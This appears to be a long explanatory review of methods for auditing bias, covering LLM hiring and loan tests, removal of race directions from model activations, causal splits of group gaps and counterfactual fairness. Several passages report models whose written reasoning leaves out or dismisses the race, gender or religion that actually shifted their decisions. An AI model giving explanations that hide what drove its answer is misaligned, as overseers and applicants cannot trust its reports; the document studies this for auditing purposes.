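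All of the gaps that emerged favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The phrases praising diversity in Meta's text don't seem to explain this, because the gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted them. Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit showed gaps in the same direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) also found this pattern in a study of 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 percent more often than men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. Wang and colleagues also compared the internals of one model, Olmo-3-32B, before and after that training. The training had shifted the final layer towards hiring women and Black candidates and slightly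 away from hiring disabled ones.

Other studies give reasons to distrust anti-bias instructions. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), telling the small model Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled a measure of racial bias in hiring, from 8.55 to 20.34. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models told to disregard race and gender with the same models when they lacked that information. The instructions mostly reduced the race and gender gaps, but they made the answers less like those given without the information and often changed how likely the model was to answer yes. An audit that measured only the gaps would miss these other effects and count the instructions as a success.

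Removing the directions worked much better in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial prompts. When résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Removing a race direction learned from other texts reduced this gap. This suggests that race was at least part of the reason, although the colleges could also signal other things, such as prestige.

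The edit's side effects varied by model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, but in the realistic one Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase. Closing even a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to match the higher one would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

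Their tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that employers normally use.

### When removal goes wrong

Nguyen and Tan had less success. They searched for a set of directions whose values could be copied from one applicant to another with the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In Gemma 2B, the best set predicted the effect of a swap about 85 percent of the time. Replacing each applicant's values with an average across races cut the bias measure by 57 percent in university admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Deleting the directions reduced bias more in admissions, but made the model reject every job applicant. Deleting the same number of random directions had the same result in hiring, so the rejections may have had little to do with race.

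The directions found for admissions also worked for hiring, but not when the researchers put the applicant's details in a bulleted list. In that format, averaging across races cut the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited 500 dimensions at a single layer. Any of these differences might explain why the two studies' results differ, and neither study shows which one does.

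Even a successful edit may leave the attribute recoverable. *Null It Out* (2020) points out that several directions can each carry part of it, so removing one is often not enough, and proposes removing them one after another. But some patterns do not lie along any direction. Suppose that members of one group have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and members of the other have (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. The group averages are identical and no straight line separates the groups, but the product of the two numbers is always 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests erasure against nonlinear predictors as well as linear ones. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method that guards against nonlinear recovery and measured how much useful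 information the model loses.

That loss matters most when the attribute is mixed up with information that the decision needs. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features that ideally each stand for one recognisable concept. In hospital notes, a feature in Gemma-2 that responded to "African American" also responded to cocaine use and incarceration. Turning it up added 51 percentage points in the smaller version and 80 in the larger to the share of patients the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent.

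In a simple task where the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, removing the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88 to 46 percent. With real clinical notes, removing all the features related to race changed the model's leaning between yes and no by less than 3 percent. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap more than removal did in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with clinical concepts in such notes. If so, a small change after removal doesn't prove that race had no influence, because the edit may have missed much of the information about race that the model uses.

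### Reasons that leave out the attribute

Ahsan and Wallace also asked the models to explain their predictions of belligerence. Although the researchers had changed the predictions by turning up a feature for race, none of the explanations mentioned race as a factor. One cited the patient's stress and anxiety instead.

Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. They examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and found no acknowledgment of race or gender in the written reasoning. In one example, the model accepted Tamika Williams, citing her transferable government IT experience, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing in part his lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

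### Searching for unstated influences

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that an auditor might not suspect. Their procedure needs the model's written reasoning but not its internals:

1. A language model reads 30 varied inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes factors that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
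2. For each factor, a language model edits inputs into pairs, with one version that adds or strengthens the factor and another that removes or weakens it. A judging model discards factors whose edits change too much else.
3. The tested model decides on the original inputs. The procedure drops any factor that the reasoning cites as a justification in more than 30 percent of these responses.
4. The tested model decides on the pairs, in growing batches. A judging model reads the reasoning for the discordant pairs, and the procedure drops any factor cited in more than 30 percent of them.
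5. The procedure flags a remaining factor if its effect is significant under McNemar's test, corrected for the number of factors.

Arcuschin and colleagues use the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that survives. By "bias" they mean only a systematic shift in decisions, and they leave it to others to judge whether the shift is unfair.

Their leading example is a loan test in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of each application, differing only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the two versions received different decisions. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by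 good credit in the other.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The gender effects they flagged all favoured women, and the racial and ethnic effects all favoured minorities. In hiring, the effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had found with many of the same résumés. The researchers also found factors that few auditors would have thought to test. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The procedure flags a preference for clear applications in the same way as a preference for a religion, although the first would be much easier for a lender to defend.

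To check the procedure, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour particular factors. The procedure caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. It missed the other six because the judging model mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the factor. On a separate sample of 100 responses, the judging model agreed with human annotators 84 percent of the time, and its errors again tended to be finding a mention where there was none. The procedure is therefore more likely to miss a real influence than to report a false one.

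The rule for what counts as citing a factor creates a bigger gap. A response that mentions race only to dismiss it counts as citing race. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, describing an applicant's background in loan decisions as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race shifted the decision anyway, the procedure would discard it as an openly stated factor, even though the response had falsely called it irrelevant. The opposite problem is that the judge may treat an influence as unstated when the reasoning cites a trait that stands in for the group but doesn't name the group.

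The edits can also produce misleading results. The quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors, and some flawed edits probably remained. The loan example gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia, an unusual combination that might affect a model for reasons other than religion. The procedure also can't find a factor that the first model doesn't propose.

### Biased reasoning and biased answers

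*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biased reasoning predicts a biased answer in five small open models, using questions designed to tempt a model into stereotyping. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them committed a crime. It gives no evidence about who did it, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information.

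The correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers was below 0.6 for every model and all 11 kinds of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. The true correlation could be stronger, because both measurements were rough. The researchers used another language model, Llama 3 70B, to label reasoning as biased, and they counted every wrong answer as biased, even if it had nothing to do with a stereotype.

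The reasoning still affected the answers. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted a model's own unbiased reasoning into the prompt, its answers generally improved, and biased reasoning made them worse. An auditor who finds a stereotype in the reasoning therefore has good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

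## Splitting a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts

Paired-input tests and searches for proxies both need access to the system. An auditor often has only records of past decisions, which show a gap between two groups but not how it arose. An auditor who also has a causal graph of the process behind the records may be able to divide the gap among the routes that produced it.

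### Direct and indirect effects

Researchers call the gap itself the total variation. It is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions:

TV = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0).

In the small Berkeley model, where X is 1 for men and 0 for women, this is 0.59 − 0.45, or 14 percentage points. The model has no confounders, so the whole gap comes from the effects of sex.

The natural direct effect is how much the women's admission rate would change if they applied to the same departments as before but the committee responded to them as if they were men. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if the committee still treated them as women but they chose departments as they would have if they had been men. "Natural" means that each person's mediators take the values they would have had under one sex or the other, rather than a value the researcher picks for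 everyone.

Write W(0) for the values the mediators would take under do(X = 0), and Y(1, W(0)) for the decision when the committee sees X = 1 but the mediators stay at W(0). Then

NDE = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = 1)

NIE = P(Y(0, W(1)) = 1) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = 1).

Y(1, W(0)) is unobservable because it combines two versions of the same person, but anyone who knows the equations can calculate how often it equals 1. Suppose the committee admits people with probability 0.1 + αX + βD, where D is 1 for people who apply to the sciences. Suppose also that men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to apply to the sciences. Plečko and Bareinboim show that the gap is then α + 0.2β, where α is the direct effect and 0.2β is the indirect effect.

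| Probability of admission | Men admitted | Women admitted | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.7D | 59% | 45% | 0 points | 14 points |
| 0.1 + 0.07X + 0.35D | 41.5% | 27.5% | 7 points | 7 points |
| 0.1 + 0.14X | 24% | 10% | 14 points | 0 points |

The gap is 14 points in every row, but only in the top row does the committee ignore sex.

### When the split depends on the starting point

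In the table, being a man raises the probability of admission by the same amount in both departments. Suppose instead that it raises the probability only in the sciences, so that the probability of admission is 0.1 + 0.2XD. The committee now admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women, which is again a gap of 14 points. If it treated the women as men, the half of them who apply to the sciences would gain 20 points each, so the direct effect is 10 points. If the women only changed departments, their admission rate would stay at 10 percent, because that is their rate in both departments. The indirect effect is therefore zero, and the two effects together leave 4 points of the gap unaccounted for.

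Those 4 points appear only when the department and the treatment change together. Starting from the men gives a different answer, because their rate would fall by the full 14 points if the committee treated them as women. To make the parts add up, Plečko and Bareinboim change one thing at a time, so the 4 points count toward whichever change comes last. They recommend averaging the results from the two orders, which here gives 12 points direct and 2 indirect.

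The starting point also matters for the real figures from Berkeley's six largest departments, assuming that the men and women who applied to each department were equally qualified. Weighting each department's difference in admission rates by the number of women who applied there gives a direct effect of almost exactly zero, so the choice of department accounts for the whole 14-point gap. Weighting by the number of men gives a direct effect of about 7 points in favour of women and an indirect effect of about 21 points in favour of men.

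Most of the discrepancy comes from department A, which favoured women by 20 points but had far more male applicants. Both calculations are correct, but one estimates how the women would have done if the committees had treated them as men, and the other estimates how the men would have done if treated as women.

### The standard fairness model

Real datasets usually have many more variables. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model sorts them into four groups: the protected attribute (X), the confounders (Z), the mediators (W) and the outcome or decision (Y).

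The attribute and the confounders (Z) may each affect the mediators (W) and the outcome, and the mediators may affect the outcome. The model also assumes that no unrecorded factor links these groups of variables, which is often doubtful. An analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within Z or within W affect one another, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these relationships don't change the size of the overall effects.

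The analyst has to decide whether each variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as an example of a confounder, since where people live can be associated with their race without either causing the other. An analyst who thinks racial segregation determined where people could live would call it a mediator. If a lender decided purely by zip code, the first analysis would label the whole racial gap spurious and the second would label it indirect, even with the same records and arithmetic.

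Under the standard fairness model, the natural direct effect is identifiable:

NDE = Σ [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, w, z) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, w, z)] · P(w | X = 0, z) · P(z),

where the sum runs over every combination of mediator values w and confounder values z. The calculation has three steps:

1. Among people with the same confounders and mediators, subtract the rate for group 0 from the rate for group 1.
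2. For each value of the confounders, average these differences using the mix of mediators found in group 0.
3. Average the results over the confounders in the whole population.

Analysts can calculate all of these proportions from the records, provided that both groups appear in each combination. When there are too many combinations to count people in each one, analysts estimate the proportions with a regression or another statistical model.

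### Adding the spurious part

Older methods only split the attribute's own influence into direct and indirect effects. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, added the part of the gap that comes from confounders. In their example, a company hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of non-believers and 40 percent of believers are highly educated. The hiring rates then differ by 40 points. Religion affects neither the decision nor anything the company looks at, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero and the entire gap is spurious.

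Zhang and Bareinboim's "causal explanation formula" combines all three parts. One way to write it uses R(a, b, c), the rate of favourable decisions when the decision-maker treats people as members of group a, their mediators follow the pattern of group b, and their confounders follow the pattern of group c:

R(a, b, c) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = a, w, z) · P(w | X = b, z) · P(z | X = c).

R(0, 0, 0) is the actual rate for group 0 and R(1, 1, 1) is the actual rate for group 1. Changing one number at a time leads from one to the other:

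- The direct part is R(1, 0, 0) − R(0, 0, 0).
- The indirect part is R(1, 1, 0) − R(1, 0, 0).
- The spurious part is R(1, 1, 1) − R(1, 1, 0).

The direct, indirect and spurious parts always add up to the total gap, whatever equations produced the data. "Spurious" is a technical term here, and the spurious part may still be discriminatory. Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of redlining, where banks and insurers refuse services to certain areas.

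The direct part in this formula uses the confounders of group 0, whereas the natural direct effect uses those of the whole population. This choice can determine whether direct discrimination is detected. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up that favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the biases cancel and the natural direct effect is zero. But the female applicants tend to be younger, so the group-specific version shows direct discrimination against women of between 3 and 4 points on average. Calculating the effect separately for each age group shows both 20-point biases.

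The parts can also cancel one another. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, invent a system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises those given weak classes. It fires 5.8 percent of teachers with weak classes and 5.8 percent of those with strong ones. But schools in rich areas have more strong classes, and the area also affects the decision. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13 percent, compared with 4.4 percent if every class were strong. A spurious difference of the same size in the opposite direction therefore cancels an effect of almost 9 percentage points.

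### Isolating particular paths

The indirect part can itself combine routes that people judge differently. Suppose that a company scores job applicants partly on a previous manager's rating and partly on years of experience. Sex affects both, and the rating also affects experience, because poorly rated employees leave sooner. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the effects along its arrows. With invented numbers, the average advantage for men might be:

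| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex → score | 1 | 1 |
| Sex → rating → score | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Sex → rating → experience → score | 2 × 0.5 × 2 | 2 |
| Sex → experience → score | 1 × 2 | 2 |

The ordinary split would give a direct effect of 1 point and an indirect effect of 6. An analyst who thinks the ratings were biased, but accepts the other differences in experience, would instead want the total for the top three paths, a path-specific effect of 5 points. In general, analysts calculate such effects by setting the attribute to one value along the chosen paths and to the other value everywhere else.

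The example has the same structure as one in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019). To remove such an effect from predictions, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) constrain the effect along the unfair paths to be close to zero when they train the model. According to Chiappa, their method then has to average over variables such as the rating and experience, which loses information about the individual applicant.

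Chiappa instead trains the model normally and corrects each applicant's data afterwards. In the example, a man would lose 2 points from his rating, the one year of experience that resulted from those points, and the 1-point bonus for being a man. His score would fall by 5, but he would keep the benefit of anything else that made his record unusually good. If the model misses part of how sex affects ratings, Chiappa expects the correction to leave some of the unfairness in place.

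### The COMPAS data

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk much more often than White ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both sides compared rates, which cannot show how race came to be associated with the scores. Plečko and Bareinboim start from a gap of 9 points between non-White and White people, and ask how much of it is direct, indirect or spurious. They treat age and sex as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge as mediators. This assumes that race can affect a person's criminal record, for instance through policing, and that nothing unrecorded, such as poverty, affects both the record and the outcome. They describe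 the 9 points as a gap in who is classified as high-risk, but their notation does not clearly separate that classification from whether the person reoffended. The gaps in the two can differ in size and cause.

In *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan gives a numerical split, but for a different gap. Mahajan trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, and it predicted high risk 32.6 points more often for Black people than for White people. Of this gap, 15.4 points were direct, 7.1 were indirect (through mediators) and 10.1 were spurious (from confounders such as age and sex). These figures describe Mahajan's model, not Northpointe's score, and have no margins of error.

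The sizes of the three parts depend on how the analyst defines the protected attribute. In a second comparison, between Black men and White women, the gap in Mahajan's model was 62 points, of which 51.3 were direct, 8.1 indirect and 2.7 spurious. Sex was a confounder in the comparison by race alone, but here it is part of the protected attribute, so some of its contribution has probably moved from the spurious part to the direct one.

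### What a model inherits and what it adds

It helps to keep apart four things that people often call "the outcome" in a case like COMPAS:

- The recorded outcome is whether the records show that the person reoffended within two years.
- The score is the tool's estimate of how likely that is.
- The yes/no prediction depends on whether the score is above a cut-off.
- The decision is what the court does, such as detaining the person.

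If the recorded outcomes used as training labels already differ between groups, a model trained on them may reproduce that gap. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, study what they call introduced unfairness, where the model creates a gap or enlarges an existing one. The basic test compares the gap in the predictions with the gap in the labels.

In the example of the car insurer that charges more for red cars, the two racial groups had the same accident rate, so the model introduced the entire difference between their predictions. Giving the model each driver's race removed that difference. Ashurst and colleagues find more generally that including the protected attribute removes the incentive to introduce such a gap, provided that training uses a suitable measure of error.

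The score and the recorded outcome can also be compared one effect at a time. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Mind the Gap* that, under the standard fairness model, the direct, indirect and spurious effects on a score exactly match those on the recorded outcome if the score uses the attribute, the confounders and the mediators and has the smallest possible average squared error. Any difference between the effects on a real score and those on the outcome is therefore an effect the model has added or removed.

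A cut-off can then widen the gap much further. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, a company used to hire 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. It trains a model whose only input is the applicant's sex, so every woman gets a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all of the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

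Plecko and Bareinboim measure this by subtracting the score from the yes/no prediction, and call the result the margin complement. It is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman and 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man. These differ by 98 percentage points, which is how much the cut-off added to the 2-point gap in the scores. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the scores were 0.6 for women and 0.9 for men, the same rule would hire everybody, and the 30-point gap in scores would become no gap in hiring.

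The small Berkeley model shows how a cut-off affects each route. Suppose a program learns each applicant's chance of admission from their sex and department, then admits anyone whose chance is at least 50 percent. When the committee ignores sex, the chance is 80 percent in the sciences and 10 percent in arts and humanities, so the program admits every science applicant and nobody else. It therefore admits 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women. The gap grows from 14 percentage points to 20, and all of the increase comes through the choice of department.

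The result is far worse with the committee that gives men a 7-point advantage. The chance of admission in the sciences is 52 percent for men and 45 percent for women, and nobody in arts and humanities comes close to 50 percent, so the program would admit 70 percent of the men and no women. Real scores are more spread out, so a cut-off will rarely have this large an effect, but the effect can still be large wherever many people score close to the cut-off. Plecko and Bareinboim therefore argue that regulators should decide separately whether a system may pass on an existing gap and whether it may enlarge one.

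They applied the method to the COMPAS data, using a cut-off of 50 percent:

| Route from race | Northpointe's score compared with recorded reoffending | Did the cut-off contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Significant effect on the score, but not on reoffending | Yes |
| Indirect, through the criminal record | Smaller effect on the score | Yes |
| Spurious, through age and sex | No significant difference | Yes |

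Finding a significant direct effect on the score but not on reoffending suggests that the score introduced the effect. It does not establish that the two effects differ, because the effect on reoffending may just be harder to measure.

Race can have a direct effect on COMPAS scores even if COMPAS does not use race as an input. ProPublica reported that the questionnaire behind the score has no question about race but includes others, such as whether a parent was ever in prison. The dataset leaves out most of the answers, so any influence that race has through them counts as direct. If an analyst had all the answers and added them to the graph as mediators, some or all of the direct effect would become indirect.

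## Asking whether one person's decision would have been different

Splitting a gap between groups produces averages, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know whether the decision about them would have been different if they had belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues turned this question into a criterion called counterfactual fairness. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with everything that group membership affects changing too.

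In symbols, let X be the protected attribute, W the other recorded features and Ŷ(x) the prediction the person would get under do(X = x). A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, W = w) = P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, W = w)

for every real attribute x and set of features w, every alternative x′ and every possible prediction y. The person's real attribute and features stay to the right of the bar on both sides because they are the evidence about who the person is. The formula uses probabilities because the records rarely reveal a person's background factors exactly.

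A name swap leaves the rest of the file unchanged, while the counterfactual test also changes the features that the attribute affects, so the two tests can disagree. The committee in the small Berkeley model passes a name swap but is not counterfactually fair, because sex affects where people apply. The car insurer that corrects for race fails a swap but is counterfactually fair, because a different race would change a driver's taste for red cars by exactly the amount the insurer subtracts.

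### One applicant, step by step

Suppose that a law school ranks applicants by 10 times their college grade average plus their entrance test score, and admits those with at least 75 points. It does not look at race. An analyst believes this invented model:

- Grades = 3.4 − 0.2X + e₁
- Test score = 36 − 4X + e₂

X is 1 for members of a disadvantaged racial group and 0 for everyone else. The background factors e₁ and e₂ are whatever puts an applicant above or below the average for their group. An applicant from group 1 has a grade average of 3.5 and a test score of 35, which gives her 70 points and a rejection. The analyst then takes three steps:

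1. Infer the background factors. The averages for her group are 3.2 and 32, so e₁ is 0.3 and e₂ is 3.
2. Change the attribute. Set X to 0 and keep e₁ and e₂ as they are.
3. Recompute the features and the prediction. Her grade average becomes 3.7 and her test score 39, which gives her 76 points and a place.

The ranking is therefore not counterfactually fair, although changing the name on her application would have left her at 70 points. If the school instead ranked applicants by 10e₁ + e₂, she would have 6 points in either group. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables the attribute does not affect. However, the school has to know her race to calculate e₁ and e₂.

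The example assumes that she would have scored the same distance above her group's average whichever group she belonged to. Nobody can check this, because her scores exist for only one group.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's average grade in the first year from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance test score. They describe three levels of assumption:

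- Level 1 uses only recorded features that the protected attributes do not affect. The researchers believed that race and sex affected both the grades and the test scores, so this level left them with nothing to use.
- Level 2 adds an unrecorded factor, which they called knowledge. It affects grades and test scores but is independent of race and sex, and the model infers its likely values for each student.
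- Level 3 uses equations like those in the example and predicts from the leftover terms, e₁ and e₂.

| Predictor | Typical error (root mean squared error) |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 2, inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3, leftover terms | 0.918 |

The two fair models have errors 5 to 6 percent larger than those of the model with all features. Some of that increase is intentional, because the researchers thought that race and sex had also biased the first-year grades, and a fair model is not supposed to predict the effect of that bias.

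They then tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair. They assumed that the fitted Level 2 model was true, used it to generate data for students with their original and altered race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, but somewhat less for the predictor that left out race and sex than for the one that used all features. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the fitted model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and test scores. These results depend on the causal model being right, which the test cannot show.

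Some parts of such a model can be checked against data. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) reran the study with two racial categories. At Level 3, the leftover terms still differed between groups defined by race and sex, although the model assumes they are independent of both. The data therefore contradict an assumption of the Level 3 model, the more accurate of the two fair models. The inferred knowledge at Level 2 passed the same check.

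### Comparing a complainant's neighbours

A court may find a single imagined comparison weak evidence and want to see a pattern. Situation testing looks for one by comparing, for example, a woman who was refused a loan with similar women and similar men who applied to the same bank. If the bank rejected the women more often, she may have a case. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, argue that this comparison is unfair to her if being a woman has already lowered her salary and savings. They still compare her with similar women, but choose the men who most resemble the man she would have been. In their example, a woman who earns $35,000 would have earned $50,796 as a man and had more in the bank.

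The method subtracts the share of rejections among the men from the share among the women, and flags any positive difference. It can also put a confidence interval around the difference. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried it on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, with a bank that ignored sex but used salaries and balances that sex had affected. The bank rejected 60.9 percent of the women, and would have rejected 38.7 percent of them had they been men. The researchers also used the law school data, with an admission rule they invented from the entry requirements of a top school. With 15 neighbours in each group, the methods flagged these numbers of people:

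| Method | Loans, women | Law school, non-white applicants | Law school, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22%) | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 (16.8%) | 256 (7.3%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| The same, also counting the complainant and her counterfactual | 420 (24.5%) | 286 (8.2%) | 99 (1.0%) |

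Flagging more people does not make a method more accurate. In the loan simulation, counterfactual fairness flagged 376 women, exactly those whose rejection would have become an approval. The fullest version of situation testing flagged all of them and 44 more. Alvarez and Ruggieri list five of the extra cases. In each, the men's group, which includes the woman's own counterfactual, contains no rejections. Since her own decision would not have changed, she must have received the loan. The method found a pattern of rejections among women like her, which could support a wider complaint against the bank, but it is odd to call this discrimination against her in particular.

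Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. In one of the five cases, the difference is 0.06, or one rejection among 16 women, and its confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.16. In another case, the bank rejected half of the women and none of the men, and the confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.71 excludes zero.

A later version, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), extends the method to people with several protected attributes. Suppose a Black woman has 70 points and needs 75 to be admitted. She would have had 73 as a Black man, 73 as a White woman and 76 as a White man. Testing race and sex separately would miss that she would have been admitted if both had been different.

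### Individuals, averages and effects that cancel

Plečko and Bareinboim object that the definition of counterfactual fairness is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody's outcome would change if their protected attribute were different, or only that the average outcome would stay the same among people with the same attribute and the same records. For example, a manager might promote half of the women with a certain record, relying partly on unrecorded impressions. If the manager would have promoted only the other half had they all been men, the average would be unchanged even though every woman's outcome would have been different.

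Ricardo Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed the criterion, replies to several critics in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva maintains that the criterion concerns individuals because it compares each person with their own counterfactual. Silva concedes that the two readings can differ, but only in "essentially useless scenarios", such as a predictor that draws a different random number for each group. This is a good answer for software that always gives the same output for the same file. The real output is then certain, so the counterfactual output can match it only by being the same for everyone with that file. The answer is less convincing for the manager, whose decisions depend on things outside the file.

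Plečko and Bareinboim also show that opposite effects can cancel out within a single person. In their example, the women at a company perform one unit better than they would have as men, but an executive's bias adds one unit to men's pay. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the company meets the criterion, even though it underpays women for their work.

Silva answers that the criterion was meant for building predictors, not for judging salaries already set. But a counterfactually fair predictor trained on these salaries would use only the background factor behind performance, which equals each employee's performance plus the male bonus, so it would reproduce the executive's bias. Silva accepts this formula and points out that the analyst chose to block the effect of sex on performance. An analyst who thinks that effect is legitimate should use a path-specific version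 of the criterion, which would let better performance raise a woman's pay.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, which requires only equal rates between groups. If they are right, building a causal model takes a great deal of work and adds very little to a check of those rates.

Half of the argument holds under the common assumption that nothing confounds the attribute, so that the groups have the same mix of background factors. In that case, if changing the attribute would leave everyone's prediction the same, the two groups must receive the same predictions overall. Bhadane and colleagues prove this direction for Berkeley without hidden factors, and Kusner and colleagues had already discussed the link in a supplement to their article. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*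 (2019) contains a related result for a weaker criterion, which requires only that the overall distribution of predictions stay the same when the attribute changes.

The link also gives an easy check, since a predictor that violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair unless there are confounders. For example, if one racial group is older on average and an insurer charges by age, the groups pay different average prices, but changing a driver's race would not change their age or price.

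Silva disagrees with the other half. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the background factor. A new predictor that repeats this factor is counterfactually fair by construction. They acknowledge that they chose the causal model themselves and that the result can fail when somebody else specifies it. Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it one, because a causal model is supposed to describe how the world works.

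Suppose the law school ranks people by how far they score above their own group's average, and that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. This ranking satisfies demographic parity. The applicant is 6 points above her group's average. If the same background factors determine her position in both groups, she would also have been 6 points above average in the other group, and the ranking is counterfactually fair. But if the correlation between a person's positions in the two groups is only 0.5, people like her would have averaged 3 points above average there, some more and some less. The ranking would then be counterfactually unfair, although every recorded score would be the same. Even an experiment could not measure this correlation, because nobody can take the test as a member of both groups.

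Silva is right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, but Rosenblatt and Witter's practical point is harder to dismiss. One of their simple methods, which needs no causal model, moves each person to the same rank in the whole population that they held in their own group. On the law school data, its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for their version of Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3.

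The simple method also keeps people from the same group in their original order, whereas the fair causal models considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter see this instability as a defect. Silva replies that first-year grades are hard to predict from these data, so even ordinary predictors will rank people quite differently from their true results. The disagreement also shows that two methods can both satisfy demographic parity and favour different people.

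### The cost of making it a rule

Satisfying the criterion may not help the people it is meant to protect. Silva considers a business owner who is more likely to default on a loan because the neighbours are prejudiced. A counterfactually fair prediction would set that disadvantage aside, but the owner would still face it after taking on the debt. Silva suggests sharing the risk through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks.

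Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, studied the downsides more generally, using the example of a college with limited places. Its stakeholders all want more students to graduate, but they give different weights, from zero upwards, to admitting more people from an underrepresented group. Whatever weight they choose, an efficient policy ranks applicants within each group by their chance of graduating and sets a cut-off for each group.

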